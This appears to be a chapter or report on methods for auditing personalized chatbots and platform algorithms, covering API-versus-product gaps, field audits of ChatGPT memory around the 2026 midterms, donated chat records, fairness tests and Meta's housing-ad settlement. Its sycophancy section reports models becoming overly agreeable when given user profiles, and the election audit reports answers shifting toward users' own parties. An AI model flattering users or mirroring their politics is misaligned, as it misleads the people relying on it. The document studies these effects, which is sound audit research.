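An API test can also miss a choice that affects everyone who uses the product. In *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, Schatto-Eckrodt, Liebig and colleagues (2025) asked whether ChatGPT favors publishers that have licensing agreements with OpenAI, such as Axel Springer, which owns the German news sites welt.de and bild.de. They compared the sources in answers from ChatGPT's web version and from the API.

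The Decoder, a technology news site, reported on a collection of more than 24,000 answers to news questions, gathered in German-speaking countries over five weeks. Two Springer sites made up about 13% of the references in the web version but only 2% through the API. One of them, Welt.de, was the most cited source in the web version and ranked 61st through the API. An auditor who tested only the API would have seen little sign of Springer's prominence in the web version.

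This doesn't prove that the licensing deal caused the difference. The web version cited established media more in general, including public broadcasters, which supplied 34.6% of its sources compared with 12.2% through the API. To test whether the deal mattered, an auditor could compare Springer's share before and after the deal took effect, or compare Springer with publishers of similar size that have no deal.

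### Models that change without notice

A developer can change a model without changing its name. Kirgis and colleagues compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results for the same 14 scenarios from Spiral-Bench, a public benchmark. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed about ten times as much harmful behavior as helpful behavior. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed. A difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change, because the results for ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same.

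The API name of this version of ChatGPT-5 was "gpt-5-chat-latest", and "latest" suggests that the model behind it may change. For some models, OpenAI also offers versions with a date in the name, which should be more stable but may no longer match the product after a product update.

Such changes can also spoil a comparison between routes. If an auditor tests the API in August and the product in October, an update in September could look like a difference between the two. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues avoided this by sending each pair of requests almost simultaneously. In a longer audit, the auditor could repeat a few control questions every day. A sudden change in one route's answers to them would suggest an update.

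### What an audit report has to state

For someone else to be able to repeat a test, an audit report has to give at least the route of access, the date, the type of account, the memory setting and the number of repeats, not just "We asked ChatGPT." An audit entry for Ruth's question about her sore knee might read: "ChatGPT website, free account, memory on, web search allowed, new chat for each question, 20 repeats on October 5 and 6, 2026, from Chicago."

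The description of the route should include the model's name and whether the auditor could verify it. Reporting that memory was on means little without a description of what the memory contained, though a real user may not want to publish that. The auditor should also report whether the repeats came from one account or many.

An auditor who studies a system's sources must also say whether they counted the pages the search returned or only those the answer cited. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that a web search through OpenAI's API returned about 37 pages on average, while the answer cited about three. The same system could look well researched or poorly sourced, depending on which list the auditor used.

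Even with a complete entry, no one can rerun the test after the developer has replaced the model. Auditors should therefore keep the full answers as well as the scores. Lipphardt and colleagues published all 400 answers, so a reader who doubts the Claude model's 78 cases can judge them again.

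## Audits through real users' accounts

In a field audit, researchers test a system through the accounts of real people who have agreed to take part. These accounts already contain months or years of conversations, so researchers don't have to invent a user or build up a history. Researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy ran a field audit of ChatGPT in the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections and reported it on the CITP Blog. They wanted to know whether ChatGPT's memory changes what it tells voters.

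OpenAI has argued that election tests should examine the product people use. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a test in which a design studio told an OpenAI model, through the API, to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 races. The model chose Democrats in 97% of its answers. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the API doesn't reflect what people experience in ChatGPT, which had declined to choose when the researchers asked it directly. That objection doesn't apply to the Princeton audit.

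### The election audit

Between October 31 and November 3, the Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all of which had competitive Senate races. The participants installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies. Some questions were about the candidates' positions or the current administration. Others were requests for voting advice or for local election news, such as "What happened at Trump's Port Huron rally?" Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

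The extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, scored the slant of each answer on a seven-point scale from −3 (favors the Democrats) to +3 (favors the Republicans). The judges read the four answers side by side in random order and weren't told which ones came from runs with memory on.

Asking each question twice in each setting let the researchers separate the effect of memory from ordinary variation. Suppose Ruth's two answers with memory score −2 and −1, and her two answers without it both score 0. The four possible pairs of an answer with memory and an answer without it have gaps of 2, 2, 1 and 1, which average 1.5. The two answers with memory differ by 1 and the two without it by 0, so ordinary variation averages 0.5. Subtracting that from 1.5 suggests that memory added 1 point to the gap. With only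 four answers this could easily be luck, but luck mostly averages out over many users and questions.

Ruth's name and city are the same for all four answers, so they can't explain the gap. They might have explained it if the researchers had compared her with Daniel.

The post's summary uses the gap between two memory-off answers as the noise floor, while its results section refers to two answers in the same setting. The second comparison is safer because memory might make answers more erratic without moving them in any particular direction. An auditor who looked only at memory-off pairs could then mistake the extra variation for a change in slant.

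### What memory changed

Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers with the same memory setting did (p < 0.001). This extra difference is roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, or 20% of the usual difference between two answers with the same setting. It was largest for questions about local election news, at 0.24 standard deviations. On those questions, answers with and without memory differed by a point or more in 38% of comparisons, compared with 24% for two answers with the same setting.

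Memory also moved answers toward the user's own party, by 0.10 standard deviations on average (p < 0.05). In 19% of comparisons, the answer with memory was closer to the user's party by a point or more, and in 14% it was further away by at least that much. The average shift toward the user's own party was 0.11 standard deviations among Democrats and 0.08 among Republicans, but the Republican shift alone could be due to chance.

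Answers shifted most on voting advice for Democrats (0.24) and on local news for Republicans (0.31). Both shifts are statistically significant, but the researchers looked at several kinds of question for each party, so these two results deserve more caution than the overall shift.

The judges found an outright endorsement in only 2 of ChatGPT's 576 voting-advice answers, both with memory on. The websites it cited leaned no further left or right with memory than without it, and a separate tone-scoring program detected no change in how it described the candidates. The researchers think the slant comes mostly from what the answers emphasize.

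The judges may share blind spots, and one of them was an OpenAI model scoring an OpenAI product. They may also have recognized some personalized answers, for example if ChatGPT mentioned the user's job. One result doesn't depend on the judges. For Democratic users, turning memory on reduced the share of answers that named the Republican candidate first from 56% to 48% (p < 0.01). For Republicans, the share fell from 59% to 56%, which could be due to chance.

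Turning memory off doesn't remove every personalization signal. ChatGPT often still has access to the user's full name, general location and usage data. If it gave Ruth and Daniel different answers because of their names, it would do so with memory on or off, and comparing the two settings wouldn't reveal the difference. So the audit measures what the memory setting adds, and the full effect of personalization could be larger. The researchers also describe their analysis as preliminary and say the numbers may change.

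### What a small average can mean

A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is far too small for one user to notice. If Ruth turns memory on and gets an answer a point closer to her party, she can't conclude that memory caused it, because answers often move that far by chance. Chance alone would move about as many answers toward the user's party as away from it, so the evidence of an effect is the difference between the 19% and the 14%.

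If a million people like the participants each asked one such question, turning memory on would move about 190,000 answers at least a point toward the user's party and 140,000 at least a point away from it. The researchers measured the slant of answers but not its effect on readers, so their results don't show how many votes the extra 50,000 answers might change.

The average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across users. It would be 0.10 standard deviations if every user's answers moved by that much, but also if 5% of users' answers moved by 2 standard deviations and the rest didn't move. The second case would be much more worrying for the people affected. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to ask each person many more questions.

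An auditor who looked only for an overall shift to the left or right would have found almost nothing. With equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a shift of 0.11 to the left in one group and 0.08 to the right in the other average out to 0.015 to the left. The effect appears only when the researchers measure each shift relative to the user's own party.

The audit also asked each question separately, while some voters have long conversations. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a graphic designer in West Virginia who spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He told it he usually votes Republican, unless the candidate belongs to the Make America Great Again movement. Memory may add little when a user states his politics this openly, but a slight slant in each reply could influence what he asks next. Rafael Batista, who studies the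 social effects of AI, told NPR that chatbots might select material that reinforces a voter's leaning.

### The same questions after the election

The Princeton researchers repeated the audit from November 11 to 14 with 167 users in the same five states. They put questions in the past tense where that made sense, so that participants now asked whom they should have voted for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) gives the results:

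| | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Extra difference with memory | 0.12 SD (p < 0.001) | 0.16 SD (p < 0.001) |
| Shift toward the user's party | 0.10 SD (p < 0.05) | 0.08 SD (p = 0.07) |
| Voting answers that named a candidate | 2 of 576 | 34 of 616 |

The shift toward the user's party was no longer statistically significant, but its size hardly changed. Two similar estimates about a week apart are better evidence of a small effect than either one alone.

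The increase in endorsements was unrelated to memory. Of the 34 answers that named a candidate, 17 came with memory on and 17 with it off, and most favored Democrats. ChatGPT's sources also changed for everyone. Before the vote, ChatGPT cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit whose official voting information OpenAI had built into the chatbot, in answering 78% of the voting-advice questions. After the vote, it cited the nonprofit for none of them.

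The researchers can't tell whether ChatGPT became less cautious because the election was over or because the questions were in the past tense. They could have separated the two explanations by also asking, before the vote, about an earlier election. Without the memory-off answers, an auditor might have blamed personalization for a change that affected all users.

### What users want and what they receive

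Few people would ask for the difference that the Princeton audit measured, but users welcome some kinds of personalization. In *Personalization in Practice*, Wang, Beeghly and colleagues asked 1,200 Americans which of 60 requests they would want a chatbot to personalize. What to make for dinner came first, chosen by 66% of participants, and two questions about Python code came last, at 21%. When participants wrote instructions for a chatbot, 264 wanted no personalization of work topics and 109 wanted it only for work.

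The researchers then compared these preferences with recommendations from the 800 ChatGPT and Gemini accounts from the previous section's comparison with the API. For each of seven questions, they found the five most common recommendations and calculated the share of all recommendations that fell outside those five. If every user got the same five movies, the score would be zero. By this measure, users received more personalization than people said they wanted, except for cuisines and dating apps.

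The finding of too much personalization is weak because some of the variety could be ordinary variation between requests. The two percentages also measure different things, since one counts people and the other counts recommendations.

The evidence of too little personalization is stronger, because random variation can only raise the personalization score. Of the 387 ChatGPT users who got a usable answer about cuisines, 378 got both Italian and Mexican, and only four got Ethiopian. ChatGPT suggested a dating app aimed at queer users to only 14 of the 77 queer participants. It suggested Grindr, an app used mainly by queer men, to 60 people, two of whom were queer men.

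Wang and colleagues also tested for differences by race and gender, and found none that were significant in most of their 22 planned comparisons. Both chatbots suggested different haircuts to men and women. Gemini also suggested different credit cards and neighborhoods, and there were early signs that the cards it suggested to men had slightly higher fees. American law restricts discrimination in advertisements for housing and credit, but it isn't clear how the law applies to a chatbot's suggestions.

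Persona-based tests gave very different results from tests with real users. When the researchers told the model behind ChatGPT to keep in mind that the user was Black, it recommended the movie *Black Panther* every time. It did so for only 6% of users described as White. Only one of the 400 real ChatGPT users, half of whom were Black, got that recommendation. A developer relying on the persona-based test might try to correct a stereotype that rarely appears in the product, and could make everyone's answers more alike in the process.

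Many participants first learned about personalization during the study. Of the ChatGPT users, 68% had not known that it kept memories, including 55% of those whose accounts contained memories. After looking at their memories, 91% said they would keep using the feature. But at the end of the study, after seeing the chatbot's answers, only 26% chose to keep personalization on.

### Donated memories

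Researchers can also ask people for a copy of the data a company holds on them, a method called data donation. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to such a copy. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 80 ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, and found 2,050 memory entries across 65 of the accounts.

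According to the abstract, ChatGPT created 96% of the memories on its own. The researchers searched the message before each new memory for terms such as "remember", "save" or "note that", and found one in only 84 cases. This search would miss requests to retain something that are worded differently, such as "From now on, answer in Spanish". The true share of automatic memories may be somewhat below 96%, though it would take a great many missed requests to change the conclusion. OpenAI's policy allows ChatGPT to save useful details without a request.

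The paper also reports that 28% of the memories contain personal data as the GDPR defines it, which includes details such as a name or a job. Only 7% fall into the law's narrower category of sensitive data, which covers matters such as health, religion and sexual orientation, but 54% of the people with memories had at least one of these. Most of the sensitive memories concerned health. OpenAI says it trains ChatGPT not to save sensitive details unless the user asks.

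GPT-4o, a language model, sorted the entries, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on the legal categories, so the 7% could be noticeably too high or too low. Agreement was 93% for what Dash and colleagues call psychological memories, which record what a person wants, feels or believes. One example described a fear of failure in career decisions. Just over half of all entries were psychological memories, but by far the most common type was a desire, which can be quite mundane.

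Dash and colleagues found that 84% of the memories followed directly from what the user had written. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people using ChatGPT for software work, participants also found ChatGPT's memories about them generally accurate, but some were out of date or came from a single conversation that the person didn't consider meaningful.

In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) found almost the same share of automatic memories in a larger donation study, which covered 179,057 conversations from 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classed over 95% of memories as automatic, even though they searched for requests in several languages and allowed for misspellings. They also estimate that 21% of the conversations contained personal health information.

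Both sets of records end by February 2026. They describe the older list of saved memories and may not apply to the summary that ChatGPT now updates in the background.

### Two weeks with 38 students

Donated memories show what a chatbot has stored but not how that affects its answers. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested the effect using real conversations and a memory they built themselves. For two weeks, 38 American students used the researchers' GPT-4.1 Mini chatbot for whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, sending an average of 90 messages each.

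The researchers then gave five models ten personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In all ten cases, the forum had decided that the poster had behaved badly. An AI judge counted an answer as too agreeable if it gave no hint that the user had done something wrong. The judge matched the majority of three human annotators 81.5% of the time.

Each model answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a short profile that a program had extracted from the history. The table shows the share of overly agreeable answers without context and the estimated change in percentage points:

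| Model | No context | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

With a profile, Gemini's rate of overly agreeable answers would rise from 30% to roughly 75%. Jain and colleagues suspect that the facts in the profile mattered less than the instruction to personalize that came with it, so a company that words its instruction differently might get quite different results. Unrelated conversations written by ChatGPT also made some models more agreeable, by 15 points in Llama's case. GPT-5.1, the newest of the five models, didn't become significantly more agreeable with either kind of user context.

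The test for mirrored political views had two of the models explain possible policies on ten subjects, such as immigration and taxes, with and without the student's history. The students rated from 1 to 4 how close each explanation was to their own views. Adding the history made no significant difference on average, but it did matter when the model could work out the student's politics. When students said that a model had described their views very accurately, they rated its explanations about 0.2 to 0.4 points closer to their own views than when the model made no guess.

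The students gave different ratings to the two explanations 48% of the time. This figure has the same weakness as the scores for recommendations. No student rated two explanations both written without the history, so we don't know how often the ratings would have differed anyway.

This result may help explain the small average effect in the Princeton study. At the end of each session, participants had ChatGPT describe their past conversations, and before the election it reported political conversations for 41% of participants. If memory changed only those people's answers, an average shift of about 0.24 standard deviations among them would produce the overall 0.10. This is only a possibility, because the researchers have not reported separate results for that group.

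### Donated records and live questions

Donated records contain what people really asked, and they can go back years. The Indian, Nigerian, Brazilian and Pakistani records begin in December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's launch. Researchers can also reuse donated records. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026) uses the same donation as Zaman and Hoque to study a different question. Collecting a record also doesn't alter the account, whereas a live question may become part of the user's history.

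Chat histories show what a system told a user, but not what it would have said under other conditions. For example, if a user's history shows that ChatGPT told her to rest her knee, researchers can't look up what ChatGPT would have said without its memories of her. Comparing her history with another user's doesn't solve this, because the two users asked different things. To measure how memory affects an answer, researchers need to ask the same question live with memory on and off.

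With live questions, the Princeton researchers could show that memory changed the chatbot's answers, but not which memory was responsible. A chatbot's own report of what information it has about a user is a poor substitute for the record. In the study by Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT answered that it did not know the user's name in 39% of the cases where the user had entered one in its settings. Princeton's figure of 41% also relies on this kind of self-report.

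The obvious solution is to use both methods with the same people. An auditor could collect Ruth's memories, ask her questions with memory on and off, then delete one memory and ask again. She would have to agree to the deletion and might want the memory back. Wang and colleagues tried the first part, but only 78 of the 238 ChatGPT users who had memories agreed to share them.

### Privacy and consent

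Their reluctance is understandable, because the memories that people did share included detailed medical histories and illegal drug use. They also included facts about friends and their children, who had not agreed to share them. A participant can't consent on their behalf, so researchers have to protect them by removing or withholding material.

Payment makes consent more complicated. Wang and colleagues offered a random half of the users an extra $0.40 for their memories, which raised the share who agreed from 21% to 44%. If 40 cents can change the decision, some participants may not have thought hard about the risks, though perhaps many didn't mind sharing. Dash and colleagues took their histories from a larger collection of 300. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) describes that collection and reports that the researchers who gathered it explained the risks to donors and paid them $5 for their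 conversations.

The Princeton participants read every answer before sharing it and could hide any part, and software then removed other sensitive details. This protects people but may hide some of the effect, because participants are most likely to remove sentences that mention something personal, which is also where memory is most visible. In the MIT study, students could delete messages, but only six did, and they deleted 14 in total.

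The timing of redaction also matters. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* says that a program removed names and other details on the donor's own computer before the upload. Zaman and Hoque describe automatic redaction of the same donation as the files arrived. If most of the redaction happened at that second step, the researchers' system would have received private details first. Wang and colleagues judged automatic redaction too weak to protect their participants, so they published lists of recommendations without the chatbots' explanations. Outsiders can check the counts but not most of the original answers.

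Some auditors avoid exposing real users' private information by using synthetic accounts, though the histories in those accounts are artificial. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested memory in five commercial chatbots this way. The APIs did not include long-term memory, so the researchers logged in by hand and used software to type the messages into the website.

### Dropouts, cost and volunteers

Field audits lose many participants. More than 500 people filled in the MIT study's first survey. The researchers invited 80 of them and 50 enrolled, but only 38 finished and passed the attention checks. Wang and colleagues limited their study to 13 questions because people in the pilot got tired and left when there were more. They also made sharing memories optional because requiring it had driven people away.

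Dropouts distort the results less when researchers compare answers from the same person. If a Princeton participant quit, both their memory-on and memory-off answers were lost, so dropouts could not create an effect of memory where none existed. They could still change the average effect if the people who left had different accounts from those who stayed.

Each of the 38 students in the MIT study received a $75 gift card, for a total of $2,850. The Chilean names test described earlier cost far less. In Zewe's MIT article *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Shomik Jain, the MIT study's lead author, acknowledged the expense but argued that involving people had revealed things that other tests had not. The cost also limits precision, because halving the margin of error on Princeton's 0.10 would require about four times as many participants.

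The volunteers probably differ from other users. People who let researchers install an extension in their browser may worry less about privacy, and may also have told ChatGPT more about themselves. If so, the Princeton audit could overstate the effect of memory on the average voter. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* required donors to have at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, which excluded casual users. How researchers collect conversations can also affect their content. *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat, which offered free chatbot access to people who agreed to share their conversations, may have attracted unusually sensitive or forbidden requests.

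Researchers can partly address unrepresentative samples. The MIT team chose whom to invite to balance gender and politics, and Wang and colleagues recruited equal numbers of Black and White men and women. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* simply calls its donors a convenience sample of people willing to share their history for money. An auditor can give more weight to Republicans or older people if the sample has too few of them. But weighting can't show how memory affects people who would never share their answers, because none of them are in the sample.

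## Audits with the developer's data

A developer's logs cover nearly all users, including people who would never share their chats with a researcher, so an audit that uses the logs doesn't depend on volunteers. The developer can also rerun a request as if someone else had sent it and randomly assign millions of users to different versions of the system.

Suppose an auditor at OpenAI wants to know how one memory affects the advice Ruth gets about her sore knee. The auditor could copy everything ChatGPT holds about her, delete the memory about the marathon from the copy, and ask both versions about the knee a thousand times. Ruth's real account would not change. A platform could also rerun its feed algorithm on an altered click history, which Morosini and colleagues note outsiders can't do.

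A rerun shows only the next answer, though. If Ruth had received different advice, she might have asked a different follow-up question, which no log contains. To measure effects that build up over weeks, a developer needs a randomized experiment, which assigns each person a version at random and then lets them use the system as they like.

### OpenAI's test with swapped names

*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether OpenAI's models treat users differently because of their names. Persona-based tests often use invented requests, but this study drew on 1.1 million English prompts from OpenAI's logs, sent by ChatGPT Plus subscribers between late 2023 and early January 2024. After software had removed personal details, a model answered the same prompt for users with different names.

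The researchers supplied the name either as a saved memory or in the user's standing instructions ("My name is Ashley"). The gender results from the two methods correlated at 0.97. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The test used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

A language model did most of the reading. It sorted prompts into 66 common tasks, such as "create resume", which together covered about a third of the prompts. It also compared pairs of answers, one for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's, and judged whether giving them to those two users would reinforce a harmful stereotype. The researchers hid which answer belonged to which name, because the model labeled almost any difference harmful when they revealed it.

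Chance alone can produce a stereotyped pair. One prompt in the study asks for projects for "ECE", which ChatGPT takes to mean either education or engineering. If it picks education half the time for everyone, a quarter of pairs will still have education for the woman and engineering for the man. The researchers therefore subtract the rate of reversed pairs:

H = P(stereotyped pair) − P(reversed pair)

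In this example H is 0.25 − 0.25, or zero. If women got education projects 60% of the time and men 50%, H would be (0.6 × 0.5) − (0.4 × 0.5), or 0.10.

On random prompts, H for gender was below 0.1%. That average includes many requests, such as simple sums, that are unlikely to elicit a stereotype, so the results by task are more informative. Open-ended tasks had the highest rates. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model, averaged above 2% when writing stories, while every other model stayed below 1% on every task. Across four models, the bias was roughly 3 to 12 times larger before the final training stage, which uses reinforcement learning. The researchers found no significant differences in answer quality by gender or race.

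Harmful racial stereotypes were generally rarer, with exceptions such as recommending Asian restaurants to people with Asian-sounding names. But the model's ratings matched human ratings less well for race than for gender, so the figures for race are less reliable.

The study also used the same language model to find broader patterns. The model read a sample of answers, listed features that might differ between groups, merged duplicates, and checked every answer for each remaining feature. A statistical test then identified the features that did differ, such as simpler language. Human raters often disagreed with the model's judgments about these features. The raters saw only chats from public collections, and OpenAI reviewed the model's summaries before publishing them, so few people had to read private conversations.

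Outsiders can't reproduce the rates because the prompts are private. But OpenAI published the text it uses to pass standing instructions to its models, so others can imitate ChatGPT through the API. Abeliuk and colleagues list several outside studies published since OpenAI's. One put a stated age, gender or nationality before a request for career advice. Another compared stating a user's traits with conveying them through an invented chat history. These studies test more kinds of cue than OpenAI did, but without its logs. OpenAI's figures cover only models from 2024 and one signal, the user's name, while ChatGPT's memory now holds far more.

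### Experiments on whole feeds

Morosini and colleagues regard platforms' own experiments as the strongest evidence of what a feed's algorithm does, but these are rare because the platform decides whether to run them. Twitter ran one for years, keeping a random 1% of users on a chronological timeline when it introduced a personalized one in 2016. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2022) compared that group, which had nearly two million daily active accounts, with a random sample of users who had the personalized timeline.

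The researchers measured how much further politicians' tweets reached in the personalized group. An amplification of 0% means equal reach, and 100% means twice the reach. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. The mainstream right gained more than the mainstream left in six of the seven countries studied. The study found no evidence that the algorithm favored the far left or far right over moderate parties.

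Because timelines were assigned at random, differences between the people in the two groups can't explain these results. The fake accounts on X couldn't be used to rule out that explanation for real users. However, the experiment doesn't show why the right gained more. The two groups also weren't fully separate, since people with a chronological timeline could still see tweets that their friends had found through the algorithm and retweeted.

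Meta let academics design a similar experiment around the 2020 US election. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues reported in 2023 that moving consenting users to a chronological feed for three months changed what they saw and reduced their time on Facebook and Instagram, but had no detectable effect on political polarization. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had changed the conditions during the experiment by taking emergency measures against misinformation. The algorithm in the comparison was therefore not the one Facebook normally used.

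### Who saw Facebook's housing ads

An advertiser on Facebook chooses a target audience, and Facebook's software decides which of those people see the ad. In *Discrimination through Optimization* (2019), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues bought ads with the same target audience and compared who saw them. Ads for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male, while ads for supermarket cashier jobs reached one that was 85% female.

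Facebook told advertisers the gender of the people it reached but not their race, so the researchers used voter records to target White people in some regions and Black people in others. The location of each view then indicated the viewer's probable race. They also made some images almost transparent, so that software could read them but people couldn't. Delivery of these ads was still skewed, which suggests that Facebook's software was responding to the image itself and not just to viewers' reactions. The researchers could test only ads they had bought, so they could not say how often other advertisers' ads were skewed.

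The legal case had already begun in August 2018, when the US Department of Housing and Urban Development filed a complaint. The Justice Department sued Meta on June 21, 2022, in its first case on algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a database of court cases, the government challenged Meta for letting advertisers target people by protected traits, offering a tool that found users resembling an advertiser's existing customers, and using an algorithm to decide who in the target audience saw an ad.

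The two sides settled immediately, and the court approved the agreement on June 27. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid $115,054, the largest penalty the law then allowed. It also agreed to stop using the customer-matching tool for housing ads and to build a "Variance Reduction System" that would make ad delivery less skewed.

### How the settlement measured skew

The Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022) compares two groups for each housing ad. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is everyone who saw the housing ad. Each eligible person is weighted by the number of ads they saw in those 30 days, so someone who saw 900 ads counts nine times as much as someone who saw 100.

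The variance is the distance between the two distributions. If women account for 55% of the eligible audience's ad views and 48% of the housing ad's views, the variance for sex is 7%. For race, which has more than two groups, Meta used the earth mover's distance, a measure of how much of one distribution has to move to match the other.

The variance measures what Facebook's software adds after the advertiser has chosen a target. An ad aimed at a mostly White suburb could be shown mostly to White people and still have a variance of zero, because the eligible audience would be mostly White too. The measure also covers only sex and estimated race or ethnicity, although the Fair Housing Act protects other traits, such as religion and disability.

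Meta doesn't store users' race, so it estimates it from surname and neighborhood. Suppose 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are White, and a Black American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a certain neighborhood. The probability that someone with that name and address is Black is

(0.3 × 3) / (0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1) = 56%

Meta used a threshold of 50%, so this person would count as Black. With a threshold of 60%, the person would fall into neither group.

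The compliance targets didn't require every ad to have a low variance. They set the share of ads, called coverage, that had to stay within 10% and within 5%. Guidehouse's *Meta VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the outside reviewer, gives these figures for ads with at least 300 views between May and August 2024:

| Measure | Target | Reported coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 90.2% | 93.7% |
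| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance of 10% or less | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Race or ethnicity, variance of 5% or less | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target, including stricter ones for ads with more than 1,000 views. Coverage for race had improved since the last four months of 2023, when Guidehouse reported 81.3% and 58.8%. Still, about one ad in six had a variance above 10% for race in 2024, and the targets would have allowed almost one in five. Because each ad is scored separately, an ad skewed toward White users can't cancel out one skewed toward Black users.

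### What the reviewer could check

Meta proposed the reviewer, a consulting firm called Guidehouse, and paid its fees. The Justice Department had to consent to the choice, and the agreement barred anyone who had worked for either side on the case from serving as reviewer. Guidehouse could ask for any information it thought necessary, and a court would settle disputes over access.

Guidehouse recalculated coverage and got exactly the same figures as Meta. But it started from totals that Meta had compiled for each ad, because data on individual users were not available. The recalculation would have caught an arithmetic error in the later steps but not necessarily a mistake in the totals. To test the earlier steps, Guidehouse created synthetic data for ten days of ad delivery and examined how Meta's process handled them.

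This revealed several weaknesses. Coverage was sensitive to the 50% threshold for race. Meta also added random noise to protect privacy, which could make the variance look smaller for ads with few views. In the real data, some samples of the eligible audience were too small, and some views were missing because Meta didn't know the user's sex or area. Guidehouse calculated the most that these last two problems could have raised coverage and found that Meta would still have passed.

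The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until June 27, 2026. That date has passed, and the agreement imposes no duties after its term, so Meta is now free to change or drop the system unless the court extended the agreement. The public record stops well before then. The agreement called for a Guidehouse report every four months, but the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*, lists five, the last revised in December 2024. The department's separate page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.’s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), was last updated on January 24, 2025. Meta had also planned to extend the system to job and credit ads, according to the real estate news site Inman (2023).

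Meta has since accepted another outside auditor. On August 26, 2026, a federal court approved its settlement with 29 states over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. Hunton's *Court Approves Meta Settlement With 29 States Over Alleged Harms to Children* (2026) explains that Meta and a committee of states will choose the auditor, who will publish summaries of each report. The auditor will have "expansive access to information and resources" and may talk to the states' attorneys general, according to NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026). The auditor will check whether Meta carries out the promised changes, such as time limits for teenagers, and won't focus on a measure like variance. But teenagers will be able to choose a chronological feed, which researchers could compare with the personalized one.

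### Access under European law

In the European Union, regulators and researchers can get access to developers' data without suing. The strictest duties in the Digital Services Act (DSA) apply to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated.

Article 37 requires these companies to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the company has met its duties under the law, including those on assessing risks and explaining recommendations. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the company must say within a month what it will do about the auditor's recommendations.

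Meta (2024) announced that over 90% of the conclusions in its audit found full compliance and that none were "adverse". This percentage counts trivial and important legal duties equally, and it doesn't measure how differently Facebook treats two users. In October 2025, the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had not given researchers adequate access to public data, which is a reason not to treat the 90% figure as proof that Meta met its legal duties.

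Under Article 40, regulators can demand data and an explanation of how an algorithm works. Researchers can apply to a national regulator for internal data if they are studying risks to society in the EU, such as effects on elections or health. They must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data. The detailed rules for this procedure, set out in a delegated act, took effect on October 29, 2025. Its examples of what researchers might request include data used to personalize recommendations and the results of companies' own experiments. A researcher could therefore ask for the results of an experiment like Twitter's if the platform had run one, but Article 40 gives no clear right to make a company run a new one.

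The Commission has begun to enforce these rules. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

A chatbot can come under the strictest rules if the Commission designates it in its own right or if it is part of a platform already designated. By the end of 2025, the Commission had not designated any chatbot, although OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, far above the threshold. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into the risks of Grok's integration into X, a designated platform.

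### How far to trust the company's evidence

All these audits depend on the company being audited. OpenAI chose which biases to measure and could have kept the results to itself. Meta compiled the totals that Guidehouse checked. A company could hide a problem more easily in these audits than in a test it didn't know about.

However, nobody outside the company can rerun a user's history. Ali and colleagues showed that Facebook skewed the delivery of ads the researchers had placed themselves, but only Meta could measure every housing ad on its platforms. Auditors should therefore respond to the objection by checking the company's data against outside tests rather than doing without the data.

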